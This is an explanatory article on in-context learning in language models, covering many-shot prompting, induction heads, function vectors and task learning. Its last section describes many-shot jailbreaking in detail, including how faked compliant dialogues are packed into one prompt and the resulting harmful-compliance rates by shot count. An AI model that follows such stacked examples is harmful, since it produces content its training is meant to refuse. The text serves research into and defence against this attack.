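# In-context learning at larger model sizes and the risks of many-shot prompting

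## What are in-context learning and many-shot prompting?

In-context learning is when a language model adapts to a task using material in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. For example, if someone types a few English words with their French equivalents, followed by one more English word, the model will usually answer with the French for it. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, do not change, so the adaptation does not carry over to the next conversation.

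Each worked example in such a prompt is called a shot, and is usually a question with its answer. Few-shot prompting uses a handful of shots, while many-shot prompting uses dozens to thousands. Many-shot prompting became practical only when models could accept much longer prompts.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, made the idea prominent. At the time, researchers usually adapted a model to each new task by fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on thousands of labelled examples. GPT-3 could often perform a task without fine-tuning. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it got 64.3% right with only an instruction (zero-shot), 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many examples as would fit in the prompt (few-shot). The few-shot score was higher than those of fine-tuned systems that, like GPT-3,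 had to answer without looking anything up. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores also tended to widen as the models grew.

### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the number of tokens it can handle at once. The instructions, shots, question and answer all take up room in the window.

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each adjust it. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. Inside the layers, components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. In "The trophy won't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a head can carry information about the trophy to the word "it". After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it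 to the text and repeats.

Finding which parts of a model as large as GPT-3 respond to the examples in a prompt means searching many components. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 attention heads each, over 9,000 heads in all, and each activation is a list of 12,288 numbers. The smallest model that Brown and colleagues trained alongside it has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 in all.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its weights based on its errors in each batch. The pretrained model is good at continuing documents, but it may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training, a mix of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), then turns it into an assistant that answers requests and refuses some of them. Some developers release both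 versions. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, an open model from 2026, comes in pretrained and instruction-tuned variants, so outsiders can compare the two.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. This theory has some evidence behind it but isn't settled. If it is right, a suitable prompt may still bring out the other characters.

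### What a shot can show

Suppose that a prompt contains these lines:

France: Paris
Japan: Tokyo
Kenya: Nairobi
Peru:

If a prompt pairs France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo on separate lines, and the last line gives only Peru, a capable model will continue with "Lima". No line names the task, and the last line would be ambiguous on its own. If the earlier lines had paired France with French and Japan with Japanese, the correct continuation would be "Spanish". Country–capital pairs have become a standard task in experiments for this reason, and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) uses them to look for task vectors, which are activations that summarise the task shown by the examples.

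It is less clear how much the model learns from the shots. It saw the capital of Peru many times in pretraining, so the shots may only indicate which of its existing skills to use. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one it has seen before. The evidence points to recognition in at least some cases. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which models performed tasks accurately even though the answers in the shots were random. It also cites a finding by Agarwal and colleagues that a list of problems without solutions can improve performance substantially.

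*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats in-context learning as a form of pattern completion. Many patterns are not tasks in the ordinary sense, such as a style or an arbitrary rule. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) describes Otter, a model that answers questions about images. Its answers were rambling without examples, but became brief when it was shown two examples with brief answers. For an arbitrary rule, the shots might label unfavourable film reviews "foo" and favourable ones "bar". The model then has to infer the rule from the examples because the labels have no meaning of their own.

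Shots can also demonstrate a persona. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) prompted pretrained models with sample conversations featuring a polite assistant so that they would answer in the same manner. In one sample the assistant declines an objectionable request, so a prompt can demonstrate even refusal. *PICLe* (2024) searches for the shots that best bring out a chosen persona. It compares how likely each candidate is under the original model and under a copy fine-tuned on that persona, and keeps the most informative ones. Developers have also used the effect for safety. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a simple prompt made models markedly better at choosing helpful, honest and harmless responses, with little or no loss of ability in the large models.

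Lampinen and colleagues propose to count all of this as in-context learning. They define it as any case where earlier text helps a model predict later text, which includes instructions, role play and working out what a pronoun refers to. The definition is useful because it covers both a list of capitals and a series of conversations with a rude assistant, but it doesn't establish that the same mechanism handles both. They suggest that different mechanisms may interact or interfere with each other.

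### From ten shots to thousands

GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 examples. Windows were around 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), and by the spring of 2024 some had reached a million. A million is now normal for a leading model. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million tokens for every current Claude model, including the smallest, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000, of which the prompt can fill 922,000. Gemma 4 has up to 256,000.

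A million tokens is about eight English novels, according to Google's *Long context*. The number of shots that fit in that space depends on the task. In Banking-77, a popular test set of customer questions, each question and its label average 27 tokens, so about 75 examples would have fit in GPT-3's window and more than 36,000 fit in a million tokens.

*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) was among the first studies to take advantage of longer context windows. It went past 1,000 shots on text tasks and found gains on several of them. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) measured such gains in a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and an 80,000-token window. The model sorted short texts into categories, such as 77 kinds of banking question or 151 kinds of request to a digital assistant. Going from 10 shots to 1,000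 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points across five datasets. On most datasets, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power never did better than the long prompt, though full fine-tuning on far more data usually did.

Images show a similar pattern. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro up to almost 2,000 examples. Its accuracy at classifying land use in satellite photographs rose from 36% with no examples to 74%, and its accuracy at recognising skin diseases rose from 33% to 56%. On many datasets the improvement was roughly log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in examples added about the same number of percentage points (around 21 for the satellite images). OpenAI's GPT-4o was more erratic. On many datasets its accuracy fell with the first examples and recovered only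 with many more. Two open models also tested did not improve.

The prompt can also include material other than shots. Google reports that Gemini learned to translate English into Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers, using a grammar book, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences in the prompt. It did about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Agents, which are models that use tools to work through long jobs, also benefit from a context window that can hold more of their own history. In *EdgeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 with a million-token window scored 4 to 6 points higher than the same model with a 200,000-token window throughout a 12-hour run, even though both could keep notes in files.

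More examples are not always better. On 6 of the 14 datasets that Jiang and colleagues tested, Gemini's score peaked before the largest number of shots. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that accuracy in some settings depended heavily on the choice of examples, falling from 68.1% to 26.5% when examples retrieved from the training data replaced random ones. Longer prompts also hurt accuracy, and the longest did worse than a prompt with no examples. Bertsch and colleagues saw almost no such harm. The difference probably lies in the tasks, since a model sorting questions into 77 categories needs to see the categories, whereas examples may only distract a model that has to reason through a problem. Even in the sorting tasks, two of the strongest models of 2024 levelled off early, and part of their gain came from learning which labels existed.

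Models can also be good at finding facts in a long prompt but poor at learning from it. *LEAPS* (2026) tested frontier models on inputs of 512,000 tokens. The models recalled facts from the text almost perfectly, but many barely beat naive baselines when they had to learn a pattern from a large number of observations. A window of a million tokens therefore sets an upper limit on how much a model can learn from its prompt, and models often fall well short of that limit.

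### Examples against prior training

In most of these tests, the shots agree with what the model learned in pretraining. Agarwal and colleagues reported that enough shots can also override pretraining biases. This finding matters most for safety, because harmful examples also work against earlier training.

The cleanest test of whether a model follows the examples in its prompt is to flip their labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples of each class with the labels swapped. For example, favourable reviews were labelled "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that ignored the examples would keep its high score, while one that followed them would fall below the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels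 to 22.5% with flipped ones, but small models' scores hardly changed. The reversal took only 32 examples, so it didn't require many-shot prompting.

Other results show limits to this effect. Google's PaLM fell to 31% in the same experiments, but its instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance, which suggests that instruction tuning strengthens a model's prior habits. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested models with the whole context window filled with flipped examples. The models learned the flipped labels better than chance but then plateaued, whereas a conventional learner would have kept improving with more examples. They also remained less certain of the flipped answers than of ordinary ones. *From Introspection to Best Practices* (2024) found that GPT-4o kept giving factual answers whatever the examples said, but cautions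 that the model may have detected the flipped rule and still answered truthfully.

### Measuring changes too small to see

Most of the results so far come from counting right answers. Safety researchers are often interested in behaviour that a model almost never shows. Counting works badly for such behaviour, so they use the probabilities that the model computes instead.

The negative log-likelihood of a response is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Lower means more likely. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, average it over many draws of shots, final questions and responses:

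NLL = average of −ln P(response | shots, final question)

| Probability of the response | Negative log-likelihood | Expected appearances in 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | about 1 | 370 |
| 0.05 | about 3 | 50 |
| 0.003 | about 5.8 | 3 |
| 0.0003 | about 8 | 0.3 |

Suppose extra shots raise the probability of a bad answer from 0.0003 to 0.003, the values in the bottom two rows. A tester who samples 100 answers before and 100 after will most likely see no bad answers either time and conclude that nothing changed. But the bad answer has become ten times as likely, so its negative log-likelihood has dropped by more than 2.

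The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long response gets a high negative log-likelihood even if every word in it is a natural choice. For example, fifty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give a negative log-likelihood of about 11. Comparing the same responses under different prompts is therefore more useful than comparing different responses. The measure also scores particular wordings, so it may not fully reflect a model becoming more likely to give the same answer in other words.

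Research outside safety also uses negative log-likelihood to distinguish how well a model predicts the start of a text from how much its predictions improve with context. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared a standard model with two unusual designs, one that gains layers during training and one that reuses the same layers. Both predicted the first few tokens of a text worse than the standard model, but their negative log-likelihood fell more as context accumulated.

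Anil and colleagues plotted the negative log-likelihood against the number of shots for six harmless tasks, including trivia and common-sense questions. With both axes on logarithmic scales, the points fell close to straight lines, which indicates a power law. Each doubling of the shots cuts the negative log-likelihood by about the same proportion.

Anthropic found similar curves for many-shot jailbreaking, in which the examples show behaviour that post-training teaches a model to refuse. Given this similarity, the ability that lets a model learn from useful examples may also let it learn from harmful ones, and both effects may grow with model size. If so, developers cannot easily remove the danger without losing the benefit, and the problem gets worse as their models improve.

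## How do models infer a task from examples, and what changes as they grow?

Researchers have found two ways a model uses the examples in its prompt, and harmful examples may work through the same mechanisms as harmless ones. The model can copy, by finding an earlier place in the prompt that resembles the current one and repeating what came next. It can also summarise, by condensing the examples into an activation that represents the task and applying that task to a new question. In a controlled comparison of models with up to 7 billion parameters, few-shot prompting depended mostly on summaries, and more so in larger models. Nobody has run the same comparison on much larger models, and some newer results suggest that a model's training can matter more than its size.

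### Copying with induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described how models copy. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Two attention heads in different layers work together to continue it:

1. The first head adds to each token's activation a record of the token before it. The activation for "sat" now records that "cat" came just before.
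2. When the model reaches the second "cat", a head in a later layer searches for an earlier token whose record matches "cat". It finds "sat".
3. The later head copies "sat" forward, which makes "sat" more likely as the next token.

The later head is the induction head. Once the model has written "sat", the same steps give "on", so it can repeat a whole passage. The rule works for any tokens, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens shown twice, where nothing learned in pretraining can help. A head qualifies if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's probability.

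The effect also shows up in ordinary text. The same team compared a model's predictions for the opening of a Harry Potter novel before and after induction heads formed. Afterwards, the model was better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which appears repeatedly. It was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tracks 34 models through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and in the same window the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models never showed this sudden improvement because they can't carry out the two-step process, but they did show it when the design was changed so that a single layer could do both steps. In small models built only from attention heads,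 ablating (disabling) the induction heads removed almost all of the benefit of context.

Olsson and colleagues considered their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning weaker for large models. They rated it medium and only correlational because they had no ablations of their full-scale models. Something else could have formed at the same time as the induction heads. For example, the models might have been learning to combine the outputs of different layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms.

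Literal copying also doesn't explain how models answer most few-shot prompts. A model that has seen "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo" can answer "Lima" for Peru, even though "Lima" appears nowhere in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues proposed that some induction heads match loosely, treating similar tokens as repeats. Loose matching might help the model predict that a city should come next, but the model still needs some representation of how the city relates to the country.

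### Task vectors and function vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found a representation of the task in a model's activations. One of their prompts is "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which the model completes with "Yellow". To separate the task from the question, they gave the model the examples followed by a dummy question, such as "Plum →", and recorded the activation at the final arrow in a middle layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" without examples and replaced the arrow's activation in that layer with the recorded one.

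The recorded activation is called a task vector. Across 18 simple tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights, it preserved about 80 to 90% of normal few-shot accuracy. With neither examples nor a task vector, the models reached only 10 to 20%.

Hendel and colleagues also inserted vectors for a different task from the one shown in the examples. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector stood for turning them into "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the examples picked the last item of a list and the vector stood for picking the first, the model picked the first 78% of the time. So the vector can override the examples in the prompt, at least for simple tasks with one-token answers.

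*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, by Eric Todd and colleagues, traces the summary to particular attention heads. Their method is easiest to follow with antonyms:

1. Collect many prompts that pair words with their opposites, such as "hot: cold" and "tall: short", and end with a new word, such as "fast". Record what each head outputs at the last token and average it over the prompts. The particular words largely cancel out, which leaves what the prompts have in common.
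2. Shuffle the answers, so that "hot" now goes with "short". The examples no longer show a consistent task, and the probability of "slow" falls.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and see how far the probability of "slow" recovers.
4. Do this for every head and for many tasks, then pick the heads with the highest average recovery. The sum of their average outputs on antonym prompts is the function vector for antonyms.

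The score in step 3 is a simple difference:

effect of a head = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, output replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

For instance, if replacing a head's output raised the probability of "slow" from 0.10 to 0.25, the head would score 0.15 on that prompt. Few heads score well. Todd and colleagues used the best 10 of 448 heads in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and the best 100 of 5,120 in the largest Llama 2. These function-vector heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples. Only some of them also behave like induction heads on other text.

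To test the vector, the researchers added it to the model's activations about a third of the way through its layers. When GPT-J continued the sentence "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", it produced an antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it. Across six tasks with no examples in the prompt, function vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the largest Llama 2's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores.

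A function vector holds more than a list of likely answers. The antonym vector translates into words related to the task, such as "negate" and "counterpart". But when Todd and colleagues built a new vector to match its top 100 words, the new vector reached only 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the original. Adding a function vector in the last layers had much less effect than adding it earlier, which suggests that the vector triggers computation in later layers and doesn't contain the answer itself.

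Some function vectors can be added and subtracted. To build a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list, the researchers added the vector for copying the last item to the vector for naming the first country's capital, then subtracted the vector for copying the first item. GPT-J got 60% right with the resulting vector, compared with 32% with ordinary ten-shot prompting. The same arithmetic mostly failed for antonyms and French translation. How a model forms a task vector is less clear, though *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a linear combination of the examples.

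### Heads that work on abstract roles

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) offer an account of what function-vector heads compute. They gave the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 two examples of a pattern made from random words, then an unfinished third. For example, after "lamp river lamp" and "seven blue seven", the correct continuation of "chalk onion" is "chalk". The model got 95% right. Because the words were random, it couldn't rely on associations between them.

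The researchers found three groups of heads that work in sequence. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words within each example and mark their roles, so "lamp" is A, "river" is B, and the second "lamp" is A again. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads work like ordinary induction heads, but on roles instead of words, and predict that an A comes next. In later layers, retrieval heads look up which word plays A in the current line and return "chalk". Ablating the strongest heads in any of the three groups quickly drove the probability of the right answer to zero. Ablating weak heads in the same layers had that effect only when almost every head was gone.

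The middle group, the symbolic induction heads, resembles function-vector heads. A head's score as a symbolic induction head had a correlation of 0.82 with its function-vector score, but only 0.13 with its score as an ordinary induction head. Yang, Campbell and colleagues conclude that the output of symbolic induction heads can be thought of as function vectors. This would make function-vector heads a more abstract relative of induction heads. However, the evidence comes from one model, and the researchers measured both scores on the same kind of puzzle. The heads' outputs also kept some information about the particular words, so the roles were not perfectly abstract.

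Some abstract heads are not function-vector heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes "concept induction heads", which copy a word's meaning rather than its tokens. Replacing their outputs with those from another translation prompt changes the meaning of the word the model produces, whereas doing the same with function-vector heads changes its language. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found that when every sum in a prompt is one too high, several heads each contribute part of an "add one" operation. None was a function-vector head. Function vectors are therefore one of several abstract mechanisms, and probably the best studied.

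### Which heads matter as models grow

Finding both kinds of head in a model doesn't show which kind is responsible for in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two kinds in 12 pretrained models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Seven came from the Pythia family, which has many sizes of one basic design. The others were four sizes of GPT-2 and the smallest Llama 2.

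The researchers gave every head an induction score, based on a repeated random sequence, and a function-vector score, based on Todd and colleagues' method. They used 26 tasks to find the function-vector heads and another 19 to test what happened without them. Each test prompt had ten shots. They then ablated between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by replacing each head's output with its average across tasks. For comparison, they ablated equal numbers of random heads.

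The strongest induction heads and the strongest function-vector heads were mostly different. In seven of the models, the top 2% by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap, and in the rest the overlap was only 5 to 15%. But in most models, the top function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90 to 95% of all heads, and the top induction heads had similarly high function-vector scores. Removing the strongest induction heads therefore also removes some heads that encode the task, so researchers may wrongly attribute the damage to the loss of copying.

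Yin and Steinhardt addressed this by rerunning the ablations. When they removed induction heads, they kept any head that was also in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa.

In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy. Above 1 billion weights, removing induction heads alone reduced accuracy little more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. Other ways of disabling heads gave similar results.

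Larger models in this range lose more without their function-vector heads, but those heads don't necessarily score higher. The Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion weights had the strongest function-vector heads, while Llama 2, the largest model in the study, had unusually weak ones. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the width of each head may partly explain this.

The controlled comparison only covers models with up to 7 billion weights. Earlier, Bansal and colleagues found that ablating induction heads in a model with 66 billion weights reduced its few-shot accuracy. But they did not control for heads that score high on both measures, so their result doesn't settle whether larger models need induction heads. Researchers have also extracted function vectors and symbolic heads from models with 70 billion weights, but they didn't test whether those models need their ordinary induction heads.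 Outsiders cannot run such tests on the leading closed models.

Yin and Steinhardt also tested models without post-training on ten-shot prompts, so their results don't show which heads matter after hundreds of shots or when the examples conflict with safety training.

In 2026, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* repeated the ablations on newly trained models of up to 3 billion weights. In its main comparison, function-vector heads again mattered more than induction heads for few-shot performance, in a standard model and in two unusual designs of the same depth. The unusual designs relied more on induction heads than the standard model did. In one of them, this was because the model grew during training by duplicating layers, and ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. The balance between copying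 and summarising therefore depends partly on how developers build and train a model.

### Two measures that disagree

Researchers disagree about induction heads partly because they use "in-context learning" to mean two different things. One is few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers on a task that the prompt demonstrates. Olsson and colleagues instead measured how much easier ordinary text becomes to predict as a document goes on. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference. It is the negative log-likelihood of the 50th token minus that of the 500th, averaged over many documents.

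Which heads matter more depends on which of the two measures is used. In models with more than about 345 million weights, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap between the two effects shrank as models grew.

The kind of text probably explains part of this. Documents repeat names and phrases, so copying helps, whereas the answer to a few-shot question is often a word that the prompt doesn't contain. The subtraction matters as well. The 2026 ablations showed that, past the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads did roughly the same harm throughout a text, while removing induction heads did more harm the further the text went on. Harm that is equal at both positions cancels out, as these invented figures show:

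| Model | Negative log-likelihood at token 50 | At token 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Without function-vector heads | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Without induction heads | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 |

Going by the last column alone, the function-vector heads look useless, even though both predictions got worse without them.

The choice of measure also affects what seems to change with size. Olsson and colleagues found that the token-loss difference settled at about 0.4 in models of many different sizes, which would suggest that larger models are no better at learning from context. Few-shot accuracy leads to a very different conclusion. Anil and colleagues measured many-shot jailbreaking by the negative log-likelihood of a particular response, which is closer to few-shot accuracy because it scores answers to the kind of question that the shots demonstrate.

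### How function-vector heads develop

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked individual heads through the training of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end of training. Many of them had begun as induction heads, with induction scores that rose early and then fell as their function-vector scores climbed. The researchers found no function-vector heads that became induction heads.

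One conjecture is that some heads first learn induction, a form of copying, and then switch to a more effective method. This fits the timing, since few-shot accuracy begins to improve when induction heads appear and keeps improving as function-vector heads develop. But it doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score.

The second conjecture is that function-vector heads combine induction with another mechanism, and that adding this mechanism lowers their induction scores. If so, heads that do no induction should matter less, but removing function-vector heads with low induction scores hurts performance a lot. This makes the first conjecture look stronger, though neither explains all the evidence.

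A direct test would prevent induction heads from forming and check whether function-vector heads still develop. This is hard because models tend to learn copying anyway. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that resetting the weights of induction heads during training left the model with more of them than it would otherwise have had. Penalising their usual attention pattern didn't stop models from learning to repeat random sequences, because they read the information they needed from a neighbouring position instead.

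### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Experiments that look only at a model's answers can include much larger models. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) used such experiments in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* to separate two abilities. In task recognition, the model works out from the examples which familiar task is wanted, such as judging whether film reviews are favourable, and then does it using what it learned in pretraining. In task learning, the model picks up a new rule from how the examples pair questions with answers.

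The researchers isolated recognition by giving the examples random labels. The model could still see film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", but the pairing carried no information. They isolated learning by removing any description of the task and replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned for every prompt. They tested three model families, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, on 16 text classification datasets.

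Task recognition hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, given eight examples with random labels, scored about 10 percentage points above chance. Task learning, tested with arbitrary labels, barely improved in small models as examples were added, but improved steadily in large ones. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and the 66-billion-weight OPT, an open model, did as well with arbitrary labels as with real ones. Improvement was slower on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

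Wei and colleagues' flipped-label tests showed that large models followed the examples even against their prior training. When the researchers instead replaced the labels "positive" and "negative" with meaningless words like "foo" and "bar", small models' performance fell far more than large models'. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights did no better than guessing, while the one with 540 billion did much better. Larger models also gained more from each additional example.

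PaLM provides the cleanest evidence about the effect of size because its three versions had the same training data and procedure. Comparisons between model families are harder to interpret. When all the example labels were flipped, the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell only to chance, and the model did not reliably follow the flipped labels. OpenAI's later text-davinci-002 did follow them, but its training differed and OpenAI had not published its size.

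In the flipped-label tests, fine-tuning PaLM on instructions made it rely more on what it had already learned. But it also raised the smallest version's accuracy with meaningless labels by 9.6 percentage points, almost to the level of a model nearly eight times as large. These results don't show how such fine-tuning affects a model's response to harmful examples.

Task learning may not really be learning. Pan and colleagues point out that a model might match a seemingly new rule to a concept from pretraining, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition.

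Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for these two abilities inside six models with 3 to 34 billion weights. They found that task recognition heads push the model's activation towards the set of possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative", while task learning heads push it towards the right label and away from the wrong ones. Induction heads mostly belonged with the recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads corresponded to roughly the top 20% for recognition but only the top 50% for learning. This makes sense, because a head that copies labels from the examples brings up the available answers without choosing between them.

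Yang, Cho and Inoue conclude that the outputs of recognition heads make effective task vectors. If so, a task vector may mostly indicate which known task the model faces. But Pan and colleagues found that the ability to recognize known tasks stayed flat across model sizes, while the ability to learn new rules grew. Most of the tasks in Yin and Steinhardt's study were familiar ones, such as antonyms and capitals, so the results don't contradict each other. Still, the growing importance of function-vector heads and the growing ability to learn new rules may have different causes.

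### When training matters more than size

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, late 2026) tests models with prompts for which copying and rule-following lead to different answers. The prompts define made-up word endings: "-or" for big, "-il" for small, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. One example shows that "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um", and two more cover small things. The model is then given "big many wug". A model that applies the definitions will prefer "wug-or-nak", while one that copies the closest example will prefer "wug-or-um".

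Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the split. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model copied, while Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model about a seventh of its size, applied the rules. Most of Yin and Steinhardt's models were also Pythia models, so models of this kind can rely on function-vector heads for familiar tasks and still copy when they have to combine two new rules.

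Checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, show the change at a fixed model size. Early in training, the closest example had the most influence on the answer. Between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the requested value ("many", in this case) became more influential. The model's accuracy passed chance at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could write out the missing form unaided only at about 3.6 trillion. Before accuracy rose, measuring it alone would have missed that the model had already begun to use its prompt differently.

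Yang, Guo and colleagues found that disabling the attention heads that favoured copying made the copied answer less likely in several models, but the preference for it remained, and no set of five heads explained most of the effect. In one small model, they used a training penalty to reduce ten such heads' attention to the copied ending almost to zero, but the model still never produced the correct form. Further training on ordinary text containing definitions didn't help a larger version either. Models began to write the missing forms after training on synthetic documents containing definitions of endings followed by questions about them.

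## How far do many harmful examples change a model's behaviour?

A few harmful examples barely affected how a leading model of 2023 handled dangerous requests, but about two hundred made it comply with 39 to 73% of them, depending on the topic. In tests with up to 256 examples, models from 2025 and 2026 varied widely, complying with 0 to 71% of harmful requests.

### The first measurements

Earlier work had shown that a handful of harmful examples could weaken a model's refusals. Anil and colleagues at Anthropic tested prompts containing hundreds. Each prompt was an invented conversation in which an assistant complies with one harmful request after another, followed by a new request for the real model. The researchers sent each prompt as a single message through the developer interface. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude did not let people insert invented earlier turns, so the plain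 form of the attack did not work there.

Most of the tests used Claude 2.0. The requests fell into four categories of content that large developers' usage policies forbid. To judge the answers, the researchers prompted Claude 2.0 to tell refusals from harmful responses, and its verdicts were correct in 98% of 2,000 cases that people had labelled by hand. This table gives the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer:

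| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

A developer who tested only prompts of up to 8 shots would have concluded that the model was safe. The rates of harmful responses began to rise sharply somewhere between 16 and 32 shots and were still rising at 205, where the prompts were nearly 70,000 tokens long. Some topics needed far more examples than others. Violent and hateful requests needed 205 shots to reach a rate that deceptive requests reached at around 70.

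Milder misbehaviour took far fewer examples. In another test, the examples showed an assistant insulting people who had asked ordinary questions. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half of the time after about 8 shots, and more than 90% of the time after 256. Developers may train their models harder against dangerous advice than against rudeness, which could explain the difference.

The researchers compared models from different developers on yes/no personality questions, using examples that gave a psychopath's answers. They tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the largest Llama 2 and the small open model Mistral 7B. With about 128 examples in the prompt, all five gave the psychopathic answer almost every time. Claude 2.0 did the same for four other traits, including narcissism and a willingness to let the ends justify the means.

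It is much easier to get a model to give malevolent answers to these questions than to get it to give dangerous instructions. Each answer is a single word, and a model that guessed would give the malevolent one half of the time. The examples may only show the model which answers are expected on the questionnaire, so a rate near 100% is weak evidence about how it would behave in any other setting.

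A separate part of the team, using its own code, repeated the attack on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for comparing jailbreaks. With 128 shots, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of 200 requests. PAIR, the best earlier method that needed no access to the model's weights, had succeeded on 2%. It uses a second model to rewrite a request repeatedly until it succeeds.

The team used GPT-4 to judge the answers, while HarmBench's creators used their own classifier. Where the two disagreed, GPT-4 usually classified the answer as harmless, so the difference in judges does not explain the gap between the two figures. The 31% may even be an underestimate. The kinds of harm with the lowest success rates also had the fewest requests in HarmBench, and therefore the fewest examples in the prompts.

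### Examples from other topics

In most of these tests, the examples covered the same topic as the final request, but Anil and colleagues also tried examples from other topics. When the final request called for deception, the attack failed if every example showed discrimination. It worked about as well as with deception examples if the examples came from all the other categories.

Deception was a favourable case for the attack. The researchers repeated the test for all four categories, each time leaving out examples of the category they were asking about. In most categories this weakened the attack somewhat, though it still succeeded more often as the number of shots increased. On HarmBench, too, examples of the same kind of harm as the final request helped the attack, mainly when there were few examples.

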